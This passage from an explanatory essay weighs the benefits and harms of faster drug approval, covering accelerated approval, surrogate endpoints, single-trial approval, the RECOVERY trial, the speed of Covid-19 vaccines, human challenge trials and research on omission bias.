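| Breast cancer, Medicare, 2012–2022 (Naci and colleagues) | 31,245 | 1,648 | 19 days |

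The two totals for all cancers conflict less than they seem. The larger study covers five times as many patients, because it includes younger people and more years, and its average gain is smaller. Naci and colleagues criticise the larger study for leaving out 47 per cent of eligible approvals, using a private database to estimate patient numbers, and accepting survival data from studies without random assignment.

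The breast cancer estimates do conflict. Medicare patients could account for up to 45 per cent of the larger one, or about 72,000 life-years, which is more than forty times what Naci and colleagues found. The two studies cover different sets of drugs, which must explain some of the gap. In the Medicare study, breast cancer drugs spent an average of 16 months under accelerated approval if they lengthened survival and 36 months if they did not. Most of the early patients therefore took drugs that did not help them live longer.

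All these estimates assume that without the programme, patients would have waited until the date of conversion. That may exaggerate the wait, since a company that could not sell its drug would have had more reason to finish the trial quickly. But some small companies might never have developed their drugs without early sales, in which case the estimates miss part of the benefit.

The gains were also expensive. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year gained. If Medicare could have bought life-years elsewhere for $150,000 each, a common American threshold for good value, the same money would have gained 134,000 life-years instead of 76,164. Melanoma drugs cost about $26,000 per life-year, well below that threshold, while breast cancer drugs cost $4.5 million per life-year.

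### How good a drug has to be

Early approval brings forward the benefit of drugs that work and exposes patients to those that do not. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* measured both periods for cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8. If similar numbers of people take each drug every year, the programme does more good than harm when:

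p × benefit × 3.1 > (1 − p) × harm × 3.8

If half the drugs work, a good drug's average benefit per patient has to be about 1.2 times the average harm of a useless one to justify early approval. If 30 per cent work, which is the share of the 90 Medicare approvals with a proven survival benefit, it has to be 2.9 times the harm. Cancer drugs that add six months of life could meet either standard, as long as the drugs that don't work are not very toxic.

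The inequality makes the programme look better than it is, because it assumes that the FDA withdraws every drug that does not work. Many such drugs have instead won regular approval based on a second surrogate endpoint, and patients may take them for decades. None of the studies measured the harm either, so nobody can yet do the calculation with real figures.

### When a surrogate misleads

A rough formula shows what has to go right for a surrogate to predict a benefit:

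net benefit = change in surrogate × benefit per unit of change − harm the surrogate does not measure

The FDA approved Sarepta's drug Exondys 51 in 2016 even though it had too little effect on its surrogate, the amount of the protein dystrophin in muscle. The drug treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which boys lose the ability to walk because their muscles lack dystrophin. It makes the body produce a shortened version of the protein. People with a milder form of the disease have 10 to 50 per cent of the normal amount, and key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10 per cent to benefit. In trials the drug produced less than 1 per cent, and patients did no better on a walking test. Sarepta still sells it and has missed the deadline for confirming that it works.

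The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab raised doubts about how much a change in the surrogate mattered. The drug clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain that many researchers believe causes the disease. The FDA's outside advisers voted against regular approval because the evidence that it slowed mental decline was too weak. In 2021 the agency instead gave it accelerated approval because it cleared plaque, and three advisers resigned. This was an odd use of a surrogate, which normally stands in for an outcome that nobody has measured yet, because researchers had already measured mental decline and the results were unconvincing.

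Other drugs have tested the same idea. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count eight antibodies that went through late-stage trials and cleared plaque well. Only two, lecanemab and donanemab, showed any sign of slowing mental decline.

Avastin failed because of the last term of the formula, harm that the surrogate misses. It delayed the growth of breast tumours in the trial that led to its approval in 2008, but four later trials showed no gain in survival, partly because more patients died from the treatment. Patients taking Oxbryta, a sickle cell drug approved in 2019, turned out to have more of the painful crises the disease causes and a higher risk of death. Pfizer withdrew it in 2024. CAST, a trial of heart-rhythm drugs from before the programme existed, is the standard warning. The drugs had a plausible mechanism and good results on the surrogate, but they increased deaths.

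Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne, also produces a shortened dystrophin. It is a gene therapy given once, at a price of $3.2 million. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Some secondary measures, such as the time to stand up, looked better, and parents argued that those gains mattered. The FDA then granted regular approval for boys who could still walk and accelerated approval for those who could not.

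Several patients who received Sarepta's treatment later died of acute liver failure. In 2025 the FDA demanded that the company stop all shipments, but it relented after families protested and again allowed treatment for boys who could walk. By then nearly 1,000 patients had received it. Researchers had learned much about its dangers but still did not know how much it helped.

AI-designed drugs face the same difficulty when the case for them rests on a predicted mechanism. A model that designs a molecule to block a protein is predicting the first term of the formula. Even a very good prediction can leave open whether blocking the protein helps patients and whether the molecule does damage elsewhere. The eight antibodies cleared plaque as intended, but six showed no sign of slowing the disease.

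AI could also cause many drugs to fail for the same reason. If a company designs 100 drugs against one mistaken target, all 100 may improve the surrogate and none will help patients. The hundredth success on the surrogate would then add almost no evidence beyond the first. A confirmatory trial of any one of the drugs would add far more, because it would test the idea behind all 100. The FDA could reasonably approve the first such drug early and make the rest wait for its confirmatory trial.

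### One trial instead of two

In February 2026 the FDA also lowered the amount of evidence it usually asks for in ordinary approvals. Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, then two of its most senior officials, announced that the default would be one pivotal trial plus "confirmatory evidence". Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, say this evidence can come from animal studies, studies of how the drug works, data on similar drugs or patients' records. Both men have since left, but a draft guidance of June 2026 supports the policy.

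The law has allowed approval based on one trial since 1997, and the practice was already common. Ramachandran (2025) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran* that two-thirds of new drugs relied on a single pivotal trial in 2024, up from less than a third in 2011. Most cancer and rare-disease drugs already relied on one trial, and according to AJMC, a managed care journal, the change is likely to matter most for drugs that treat common diseases.

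A second trial guards against lucky results. In the table, 1,000 drugs enter trials that each pass 90 per cent of good drugs and 2.5 per cent of useless ones.

| Share that work | Trials required | Good drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 50% | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 10% | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
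| 10% | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

When half the drugs work, the second trial keeps out 12 useless drugs and wrongly rejects 45 good ones. Patients are then better off with one trial, unless a useless drug does nearly four times as much harm as a good one does good. When only a tenth of the drugs work, the second trial keeps out 22 useless drugs and wrongly rejects 9 good ones. About 58 per cent of drugs now succeed in Phase 3, so the new default is defensible for the drugs that companies test today. It would become much riskier if AI filled late-stage trials with weak candidates.

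Prasad and Makary accept that requiring two trials has "a powerful theoretical basis", according to BioSpace's *It's Official*, but argue that one well-designed trial can now be enough. The arithmetic partly supports them, since a single trial with a strict enough threshold can protect against chance results as well as two ordinary ones, and pass as many good drugs, with about 20 per cent fewer patients in total. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001 on similar terms. They want results "considerably stronger" than the usual standard, and in September 2026 their leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", as Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports.

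If the threshold stays the same, the confirmatory evidence has to distinguish good drugs from useless ones as well as the missing trial would have. A good drug is 36 times as likely as a useless one to pass a trial like those in the table (90 per cent divided by 2.5). Few animal experiments discriminate that well, and drugs that look good in animals often fail in people. An AI prediction used as confirmatory evidence would have to meet the same standard.

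A single trial is also more vulnerable to mistakes in how researchers run it. In an example from Clinical Supply Leader, there is a 4 per cent chance that a problem such as badly stored medicine ruins a trial's data. With two independent trials, the chance that both are ruined is 0.16 per cent. A stricter threshold does not protect against such mistakes, because a flawed trial can produce a strong but wrong result.

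How many lives the policy saves depends on when companies would have run the second trial. If they would have run both trials at once, dropping one saves money and requires fewer volunteers but may not bring the drug to patients much sooner. The savings could still persuade companies to test drugs they would otherwise have abandoned.

*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. Before the announcement, Ramachandran testified that the FDA should require more than one trial except in rare circumstances or when the confirmatory evidence is robust. She also pointed out that the agency has approved drugs whose pivotal trials missed their main goals, often without asking for further studies of those goals.

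For some rare diseases even one conventional trial may be impossible, and the FDA has opened a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments that can be justified by how they act on the cause of the disease. Fewer than 150 Americans are known to have Barth syndrome, an inherited disease that weakens the heart. If all of them joined a trial, it could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, four times the size Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed for a pancreatic cancer drug. A regulator who insisted on ordinary proof would in practice refuse any treatment with a smaller effect.

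The case for relying on a mechanism is strongest when a disease has one known cause, the treatment corrects it directly, and patients would otherwise soon die or permanently lose abilities. Yet Exondys 51 acts on the known cause of Duchenne and still produced too little dystrophin. The FDA could reduce this risk by stating in advance how large a change it expects, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues recommend for all surrogates.

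### Making early approval reversible

The argument for approving a drug early depends heavily on being able to stop its use if it fails. That requires a completed trial, which is much less likely if patients can get the drug from their doctor. The lymphoma drug Folotyn received accelerated approval in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. Doctors came to treat it as standard care, it became harder to enrol patients in a trial, and the drug's owner sold it to another company. The current trial should end in 2030, 21 years after approval.

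The FDA now counts a confirmatory trial as under way if it has begun enrolling, is making progress and has a realistic completion date. The median length of a confirmatory trial is 17 months. If no drug in the Medicare study had spent longer than that under accelerated approval, the cost per life-year would have fallen by about a third, from $263,000 to $179,000.

The rule is hard on small companies that need income from sales to pay for research. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes a drug for Barth syndrome, would receive a voucher for faster FDA review on approval, and had planned to sell it to fund the confirmatory trial. It therefore could not start the trial before approval, as the FDA wanted. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients. Public funding for confirmatory trials in very rare diseases would avoid this problem.

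A deadline has little force if nothing happens when a company misses it or its trial fails. The FDA has become firmer with cancer drugs, withdrawing six accelerated approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. It was slower with Ocaliva, a liver drug it had approved in 2016. By 2024, trials had failed to show that Ocaliva prevented deaths or liver transplants, and some patients had had serious liver injuries. The FDA refused to convert the accelerated approval to a full one but left the drug on sale while it considered more data, including a comparison with untreated patients' records that made the drug look helpful. It asked the company to withdraw Ocaliva in 2025, after finding more safety problems.

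During such a wait, patients outside the trial have less protection than those in it. A trial has a safety board that can stop it if the drug harms too many people, but nobody does the same for patients who get the drug from their own doctor. Many of these patients do not know that the drug's benefit is unconfirmed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues suggest asking them for the same kind of informed consent that trial volunteers give.

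Enforcement also takes staff, and the FDA is still short of people after the job cuts of 2025. If AI greatly increases the number of early approvals, the agency will have more trials to follow up on and more failed drugs to withdraw. Much of the work skipped before approval still has to be done afterward, when companies and patients have more reason to resist the result.

Insurers could give companies a financial reason to finish their trials, since a company can now earn the full price while its trial is late. Between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose confirmatory trials had missed their original deadlines. Naci and colleagues propose that Medicare pay less until a drug has shown a benefit. Medicare went further with aducanumab and similar drugs, agreeing to pay only where doctors were collecting evidence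 on how patients fared.

Lower payments would hurt companies whether or not their drugs work, at least until the results arrive. Insurers can instead pay in full and claim money back if the drug fails. Reviewers of a gene therapy for the blood disease beta thalassaemia calculated that $2.1 million, spread over five years, would be good value if the maker refunded 80 per cent for each patient who still needed transfusions. But a bankrupt company cannot give refunds, and insurers say that some manufacturers have cancelled such contracts when their drugs performed badly.

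Some critics of the FDA would approve any safe drug without proof that it works. Kaltenboeck and colleagues put this idea to drug companies, insurers and patient groups, and all of them rejected it. Insurers might refuse to cover such drugs, so only patients who could pay would get them, and companies would have little reason to find out whether the drugs worked.

Even when the system works well, withdrawal comes too late for patients who have already had an irreversible treatment. Patients can stop taking a pill when a trial fails, but the boys who received Elevidys, a gene therapy, will live with its effects whatever later trials find. A regulator should therefore ask for more evidence before approving a one-time treatment than before approving a pill for an equally serious disease, unless patients would lose even more by waiting.

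## The pandemic: fast decisions with and without good trials

A company can take years to find out whether a drug approved early helps patients. But in 2020 Covid-19 killed many hospital patients within weeks, so the harm from both delay and error soon appeared in the death counts. That spring doctors tried two cheap old drugs, hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone, and learned very different things from them.

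### Two drugs in the spring of 2020

Hydroxychloroquine treats malaria and lupus. Laboratory tests suggested that it might also act against the coronavirus, and in March 2020 a French study of 36 patients seemed to confirm this. By the sixth day, 70 per cent of the treated patients had cleared the virus, compared with 12.5 per cent of the others. But the researchers had not assigned patients at random. They had also left out six treated patients, including one who died and three who went to intensive care, according to the review *Hydroxychloroquine and Coronavirus Disease 2019*. The journal retracted the study in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

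The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in hospitals on 28 March 2020. American doctors prescribed it 80 times as often that month as a year earlier, and people with lupus ran short of it, according to *COVID-19 and a Tale of Three Drugs*. In one group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York, 59 per cent (about 810) received it. They could have made up half of a decisive trial, but nobody had randomised them, so their doctors could not reliably tell whether the drug was helping.

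British doctors gave the same drug within a trial called RECOVERY. It began enrolling on 19 March, nine days after its organisers submitted the plan. A computer assigned each patient at random to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs, including hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation. By 8 June, 11,303 patients at 175 hospitals had joined. The table shows how many died within 28 days, using figures from *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, by the RECOVERY Collaborative Group, and the review *Current COVID-19 treatments*.

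| Drug and patients | Died on the drug | Died on usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 27.0% of 1,561 | 25.0% of 3,155 |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 22.9% of 2,104 | 25.7% of 4,321 |
| Dexamethasone, on a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Dexamethasone, on oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Dexamethasone, on neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The organisers stopped giving new patients hydroxychloroquine on 5 June, and the FDA revoked the drug's authorisation ten days later. On 16 June, 98 days after submitting their plan, the organisers announced that dexamethasone saved lives.

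Doctors learned whom to treat from the breakdown by breathing support. Giving dexamethasone to everyone would have prevented about 28 deaths per 1,000 patients like those in the trial. Giving it only to those on oxygen or a ventilator would have prevented about 37, if the apparent harm to the rest was real. That harm could have been due to chance, but those patients showed no sign of benefit.

RECOVERY had to be large, because a trial needs about 3,700 patients in each of two equal groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 25.7 to 22.9 per cent. Six other randomised trials of steroids found no difference in deaths, according to *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically ill COVID-19 patients*. A doctor who relied on any one of them could have dismissed a drug that worked (a Type II error). Research on hydroxychloroquine was even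 more scattered. Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, combined 26 randomised trials, one of which had enrolled two patients.

The trial was fast partly because it required little work from busy staff. They filled in short online forms, and the organisers took much of the follow-up data from existing health service records. Nearly any patient admitted with Covid-19 could join, at ordinary hospitals as well as research centres. The organisers also compared every drug with the same group of patients. With groups of equal size, testing four drugs together takes five groups instead of the eight needed for separate trials. Because the drugs were already in hospital pharmacies, doctors could act on the results the same day.

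RECOVERY could still have been faster. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimated that only 10 to 15 per cent of eligible patients joined, and that participating hospitals enrolled between 3 and 80 per cent of theirs. They calculated that if half had joined, the dexamethasone result would have arrived on 9 April and saved 2,880 lives in Britain by mid-July. That figure is too high, because enrolment would have ended on 1 April and the last patients' 28-day results would not have been complete until the end of the month, after the first wave had peaked. It also includes about 260 people whom the real announcement saved.

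Knowlson and Torgerson's estimate of the harm from waiting for peer review is more reliable. They estimate that more than 200 additional people would have died in Britain alone if RECOVERY's organisers had waited for a journal to publish the dexamethasone result. The organisers announced it a month before publication, and some critics objected, but the published paper differed only trivially from the announcement.

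Peer review did not keep out a bad paper, either. On 22 May *The Lancet* published a study, supposedly of hospital records from around the world, which reported that hydroxychloroquine increased deaths. France stopped enrolling patients in its trials of the drug. *COVID-19 therapeutics* recounts that some of the study's authors retracted it on 5 June because they could not get the data independently audited. If every country had stopped its trials, doctors would have been left with two unreliable studies, one in favour of the drug and one against it.

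In February 2020, researchers using AI software from BenevolentAI, whose eczema drug later failed, suggested that the arthritis drug baricitinib might help Covid-19 patients. RECOVERY later tested it, and about 12 per cent of some 4,000 patients who received the drug died, compared with 14 per cent of a similar number who did not. The prediction was right, but hydroxychloroquine also had a plausible mechanism in early 2020, and doctors needed trials to find out which drug worked.

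### The retracted death toll

In January 2024 Pradelle and colleagues, in *Deaths induced by compassionate use of hydroxychloroquine during the first COVID-19 wave*, estimated that the drug had killed 16,990 hospital patients in six countries, 12,739 of them in the United States. Their method was close to this:

deaths = patients in hospital × share given the drug × death rate × added risk

The paper took its figure for the added risk, 11 per cent, from Axfors and colleagues. The journal retracted the paper that August. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, quotes the publisher's two reasons: the Belgian data were unreliable, and the researchers had wrongly assumed that all patients received the same drug treatment.

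The Belgian data hardly affect the total. Belgium accounted for 240 of the deaths, so leaving it out would still give 16,750.

The second and much more serious reason is that 89 per cent of the statistical weight behind the 11 per cent came from RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's Solidarity trial, which both used high doses. Solidarity patients were due to receive 5,200 milligrams over the first five days, while the usual Belgian course was 2,400. Beaudart et al. (2025) repeated the analysis for trials with doses no higher than the Belgian one and found odds of death 6 per cent lower on the drug, with a margin of error from 44 per cent lower to 59 per cent higher. This result gives no support for applying an 11 per cent increase to patients who took low doses, though it doesn't prove that those doses were safe.

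The estimate by Pradelle and colleagues has two further problems. The 11 per cent was an increase in the odds of death, which at RECOVERY's death rate means about 8 per cent more deaths. Their wording suggests they treated the two as the same, and if so, correcting this would reduce the total to roughly 12,000. Their published range, 6,267 to 19,256, also accounts for uncertainty about how many patients took the drug but not about how dangerous it was. The margin of error on the added risk is 2 to 20 per cent, which on their method would widen the range to about 1,100 to 35,000.

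The number of deaths is therefore unknown and could be small, but the retraction gives no new reason to use the drug. Axfors and colleagues later removed a retracted trial from their analysis, and their 2024 *Author Correction* gives the same 11 per cent. No dose in any of these analyses clearly reduced deaths.

### Eleven months to a vaccine

Late-stage vaccine trials typically take five to ten years. For Covid-19, the whole process took eleven months.

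| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin their late-stage trials |
| 9 November | Pfizer reports that its vaccine works |
| 2 December | Britain authorises Pfizer's vaccine |
| 8 December | Britain gives the first dose outside a trial |

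Companies saved most of the time by overlapping steps that they normally take one after another. They made millions of doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked, and governments covered much of the risk, as the United States did through Operation Warp Speed. Pfizer ran its trial phases under a single plan, and regulators examined data as they arrived. Researchers had also worked for years on the mRNA method that both companies used.

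The late-stage trials were full size: each enrolled at least 30,000 people and gave them two doses three or four weeks apart. The companies then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus. In Pfizer's trial, 170 did, 162 of them in the placebo group. The FDA also wanted half the participants followed for at least two months after their second dose, to look for side effects.

Releasing the vaccines in July without those trials would have helped less than one might expect, because factories had made few doses by then. It would also have risked releasing a vaccine that worked poorly. CureVac's vaccine, which also used mRNA, prevented fewer than half of cases in its late-stage trial, and the company withdrew it.

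### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the year from 8 December 2020. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved*, estimated that vaccines prevented 2.5 million deaths over nearly four years, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. They attributed 57 per cent of the lives saved to the Omicron period, which began as Watson's year was ending. That leaves about 1.1 million for roughly the same year in which Watson's team estimated 19.8 million.

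Part of the gap comes from how Watson and colleagues counted deaths. They fitted their model to excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) because many countries record Covid-19 deaths poorly. Fitting it to officially reported deaths instead gives an estimate of 14.4 million. They also included 4.3 million people whom vaccines protected indirectly by slowing the spread. Neither choice explains most of the gap.

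Their assumption about behaviour matters more. They simulated a world without vaccines but let people mix as they actually did in 2021, when many were going out because they or their neighbours had been vaccinated. In this simulation 31.4 million people die in the year, compared with the model's estimate of about 6.4 million Covid-19 deaths in the whole pandemic before vaccination began. The more dangerous Delta variant would have made 2021 worse, but governments and frightened citizens would hardly have carried on as normal through a year five times as deadly. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to predict such reactions.

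Ioannidis and colleagues used estimates of how many people in each age group caught the virus, how often it killed them and how well vaccines protected them, rather than simulating an epidemic. Their total of deaths prevented rises or falls in proportion to the assumed death rate, which researchers still dispute. Ioannidis dismissed the higher figures as "2021 speculations", according to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*. The team also estimated that vaccines saved 14.8 million life-years. That is only about six for each death prevented, because most of the people saved were old.

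Dividing each total by the months it covers gives a crude estimate of the lives saved by having the vaccines a month sooner, about 54,000 using one total and 1.65 million using the other. The harm from a month's delay is therefore uncertain by a factor of thirty, even for medical products as closely watched as these vaccines.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, March 2020) proposed a faster way to test vaccines. In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then expose all of them to the virus, so they don't have to wait for natural infections. By late July more than 32,000 people had registered as willing to take part.

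In *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020) estimated what such a trial would save. They imagined a trial of 250 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 25, 200 of whom would get the vaccine. The table shows their results for a vaccine that is 50 per cent effective, assuming that trials start on 1 August 2020 and people become more careful as deaths rise. An adaptive trial is an ordinary trial that can stop as soon as the results are clear.

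| Trial | Days until approval | US deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial of fixed length | 476 | 3,000 |
| Adaptive trial | about 250 | 25,900 |
| Challenge trial, 30 days to set up | 221 | 34,400 |
| Challenge trial, 90 days to set up | 281 | 17,600 |

A challenge trial that was ready in a month would save about a month and 8,000 lives compared with an adaptive trial, but one that took three months to prepare would take about a month longer and lose about 8,000 more lives. Letting an ordinary trial stop early would save more, nearly 23,000 lives, without deliberately infecting anyone.

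The obvious objection is the danger to volunteers. Researchers who study typhoid this way can cure it with antibiotics, but in 2020 Covid-19 had no such cure, as *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* pointed out. Some scientists said that even one death among healthy volunteers would be unconscionable. Berry and colleagues replied that it could be equally unconscionable to let tens of thousands die by turning away volunteers who understood the risk. Under their assumptions, about 135 volunteers would catch the virus. If it killed one in 10,000 healthy people of that age who caught it, the chance of any death in the trial would be a little over 1 per cent.

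A challenge trial also provides less information than a normal trial. Testing a vaccine on young volunteers cannot show how well it protects old people, who accounted for most deaths. Two hundred vaccinated people are too few to reveal uncommon harms, so Berry and colleagues added a safety study of 5,000 people. That study would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one case of an injury that affects one person in 5,000, compared with 95 per cent for a normal trial that vaccinates 15,000.

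Preparation took too long. British researchers infected the first volunteers in March 2021, a year after the proposal and three months after vaccination had begun. Pfizer's ordinary trial had led to the first public vaccinations in 134 days, faster than any design in the table. It helped that infections were common that autumn and the vaccine was about 95 per cent effective. Berry and colleagues had also allowed 120 days for preparing and reviewing the application, while Britain authorised the vaccine 23 days after Pfizer's first announcement. Berry and colleagues suggested keeping a suitable virus and test sites ready as insurance, which would make more sense if done before the next pandemic starts.

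### What ordinary diseases lack

Covid-19 gave researchers an unusually large number of patients to study. British hospitals admitted about 115,000 by 8 June 2020, so RECOVERY could be a very large trial while enrolling only a small minority of them. By contrast, Insilico plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres to test its lung-disease drug rentosertib. Fewer than 150 Americans are known to have Barth syndrome, so simple forms could not make a trial of that disease nearly as large as RECOVERY.

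RECOVERY also needed to follow each patient for only 28 days to measure survival. Trials of osteoporosis drugs take three to five years because fractures are infrequent, and a trial in early Alzheimer's disease has to run long enough for patients' memory to decline. The vaccine trials finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast, and they would have taken longer if lockdowns had suppressed it.

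Governments paid for much of the fast work. Public funders supported RECOVERY, which tested old drugs that companies had little reason to test. Governments also bought vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, which made sense because each month of the pandemic was so destructive. For most diseases, a government that built a factory for every drug entering Phase 3 would waste the money spent on more than four in ten of those factories.

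Easier enrolment would help with common diseases that kill quickly, such as heart attacks, strokes and severe infections. Knowlson and Torgerson note that, long before the pandemic, hospitals differed widely in how many eligible patients they enrolled. Sharing comparison groups could also reduce the number of volunteers needed if AI produces many drugs for the same disease. If every ten drugs shared one comparison group, testing 10,000 drugs in Phase 3 would take about 3.5 million people instead of 6.3 million.

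## Whose deaths count, and for how much: surveys, experiments and moral argument

A trial can show how many people a drug saves or kills, but not whether a death from a bad drug is worse than a death from waiting for a good one. Many people feel that it is. Psychologists have measured this feeling in volunteers, and some researchers have asked patients how they would weigh the two risks. Whether regulators should share the feeling is a moral question.

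### What patients would choose

Montazerhodjat and Lo took their estimates of harm from national figures on disease and disability. Lo later worked with Chaudhuri, Adamson and others on *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (2023). They used patients' own preferences instead, working out how strict the trial of a heart device should be from choices that heart-failure patients had made in a survey.

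The survey was a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between imaginary treatments. One device might add a year of life but need riskier surgery, while another adds less and is safer. Statisticians infer from these choices how much risk people would accept. In a common version of the method, they give each feature a weight and add up the weighted features to get a score U for each device. Then:

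chance of choosing device A over device B = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

If the scores are equal, half the respondents should choose each device. If A scores one unit higher, 73 per cent should choose A. The statisticians look for the weights that best fit the real choices, then use them to calculate, for example, how many months of life would make up for a given risk of complications.

Chaudhuri and colleagues imagined a device with an even chance of working. If it worked, it would give patients an extra year of life, though with marked limits on physical activity. Either way, it would kill an extra 0.5 per cent of patients within 30 days and cause complications in an extra 10 per cent. With 600 patients in each group of the trial, the best Type I error rate was 3.2 per cent, and 83.2 per cent of devices that worked would pass.

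This rate is close to the usual 2.5 per cent. Compared with the usual rule, it would pass 7 more of every 1,000 useless devices and about 30 more of every 1,000 good ones. The patients' choices implied that a wrong approval was 3.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal, because even a good device brought risks that offset much of its benefit. The usual rule would suit patients who thought a wrong approval about 4.7 times as bad, by the formula used earlier for the pancreatic cancer drug. If the two errors were equally bad, the best rate would be about 8 per cent.

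The result depends heavily on the device:

| Imagined device | Harm of a wrong approval, relative to a wrong refusal | Best Type I rate |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 3.52 | 3.2% |
| Extra complications in 5% of patients instead of 10% | 1.05 | 7.7% |
| No extra deaths from the device | 2.29 | 4.5% |
| Adds 0.9 years of life instead of 1 | 6.41 | 2.0% |
| Adds 0.8 years of life instead of 1 | 36.26 | 0.4% |

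If the device added less than about nine months, the average patient would not want it even if it worked.

Patients also disagreed with each other. For a more risk-tolerant group, many of whom already had a heart device, the best Type I rate was 9.4 per cent, almost four times the usual limit. A risk-averse group, more often people who had never had a device, would have rejected the device being studied without a trial, because in their view its risks outweighed an extra year of life. No single threshold can suit both groups. Approving a device at least lets cautious patients decline it, provided they know how weak the evidence is, whereas refusing it takes the choice away from everyone. Device makers, which stand to gain from looser tests, and the FDA helped pay for the study.

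The figures also suggest that patients gave extra weight to deaths caused by the device. An extra 1 per cent chance of dying within 30 days mattered to them as much as two months of extra life. At that rate, certain death within 30 days would be as bad as losing more than 16 years, far longer than most people with such severe heart failure live. The patients may have overestimated small risks, as people often do, or felt that dying from a treatment is worse than dying from the disease.

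### Harm by action and harm by inaction

Psychologists call this second tendency omission bias, which means judging harm caused by acting more severely than equal or greater harm allowed by doing nothing. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes a test of it that Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron ran in 1990 with a question about vaccines. Participants imagined that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. They gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

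Someone who wanted only to keep the child alive would accept any vaccine death rate below 10, the rate for flu. Most participants stopped well below 9. These reluctant participants accepted about 5 on average, as if one death from the vaccine were as bad as two from the flu, and some would accept no risk at all. The reluctance fell sharply when the researchers said the children the vaccine killed would have died of flu anyway. The abstract of Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* reports that reluctance grew when participants heard that only some children were at risk from the vaccine but no test could identify them. New drugs often resemble that last case, because doctors may know a drug is dangerous to a few patients but not which ones.

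Counting some deaths twice as heavily as others can reverse a decision. In the invented example of the antibiotic synthecin, delaying an effective cream by two years lost 2,000 lives, and approving a useless one lost 1,200. If each death from the bad approval counts double, the second loss becomes 2,400, which is larger than the first.

Other researchers doubt that the bias is so strong. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) put a new version of the question to 103 students and 192 other adults. When the vaccine and the disease were equally risky, a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate. Participants seemed to choose the option they expected to regret less if it went badly, which for many meant vaccinating. Connolly and Reb also showed that the way earlier studies measured preferences could make a majority look opposed to vaccination when it was not.

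In *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* (2020), Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani asked 202 women to imagine that their one-year-old was ill, either from a vaccine or from the disease it prevents. The women rated the same symptoms as equally severe in both cases and remembered them equally well. If people do object more to harm from a vaccine, it is probably not because they think the suffering itself is worse.

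The evidence is better for moral blame. In one classic story, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. He either recommends it or says nothing when the opponent happens to choose it. Ten of 33 participants thought recommending it was worse, and the other 23 saw no difference. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman used 313 people to repeat an experiment from the same 1991 paper. According to FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in a database of replications, they again found that people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions.

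*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found that people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. At that size, the average person judging a harmful act is harsher than about two-thirds of people judging a harmful omission. The true effect could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

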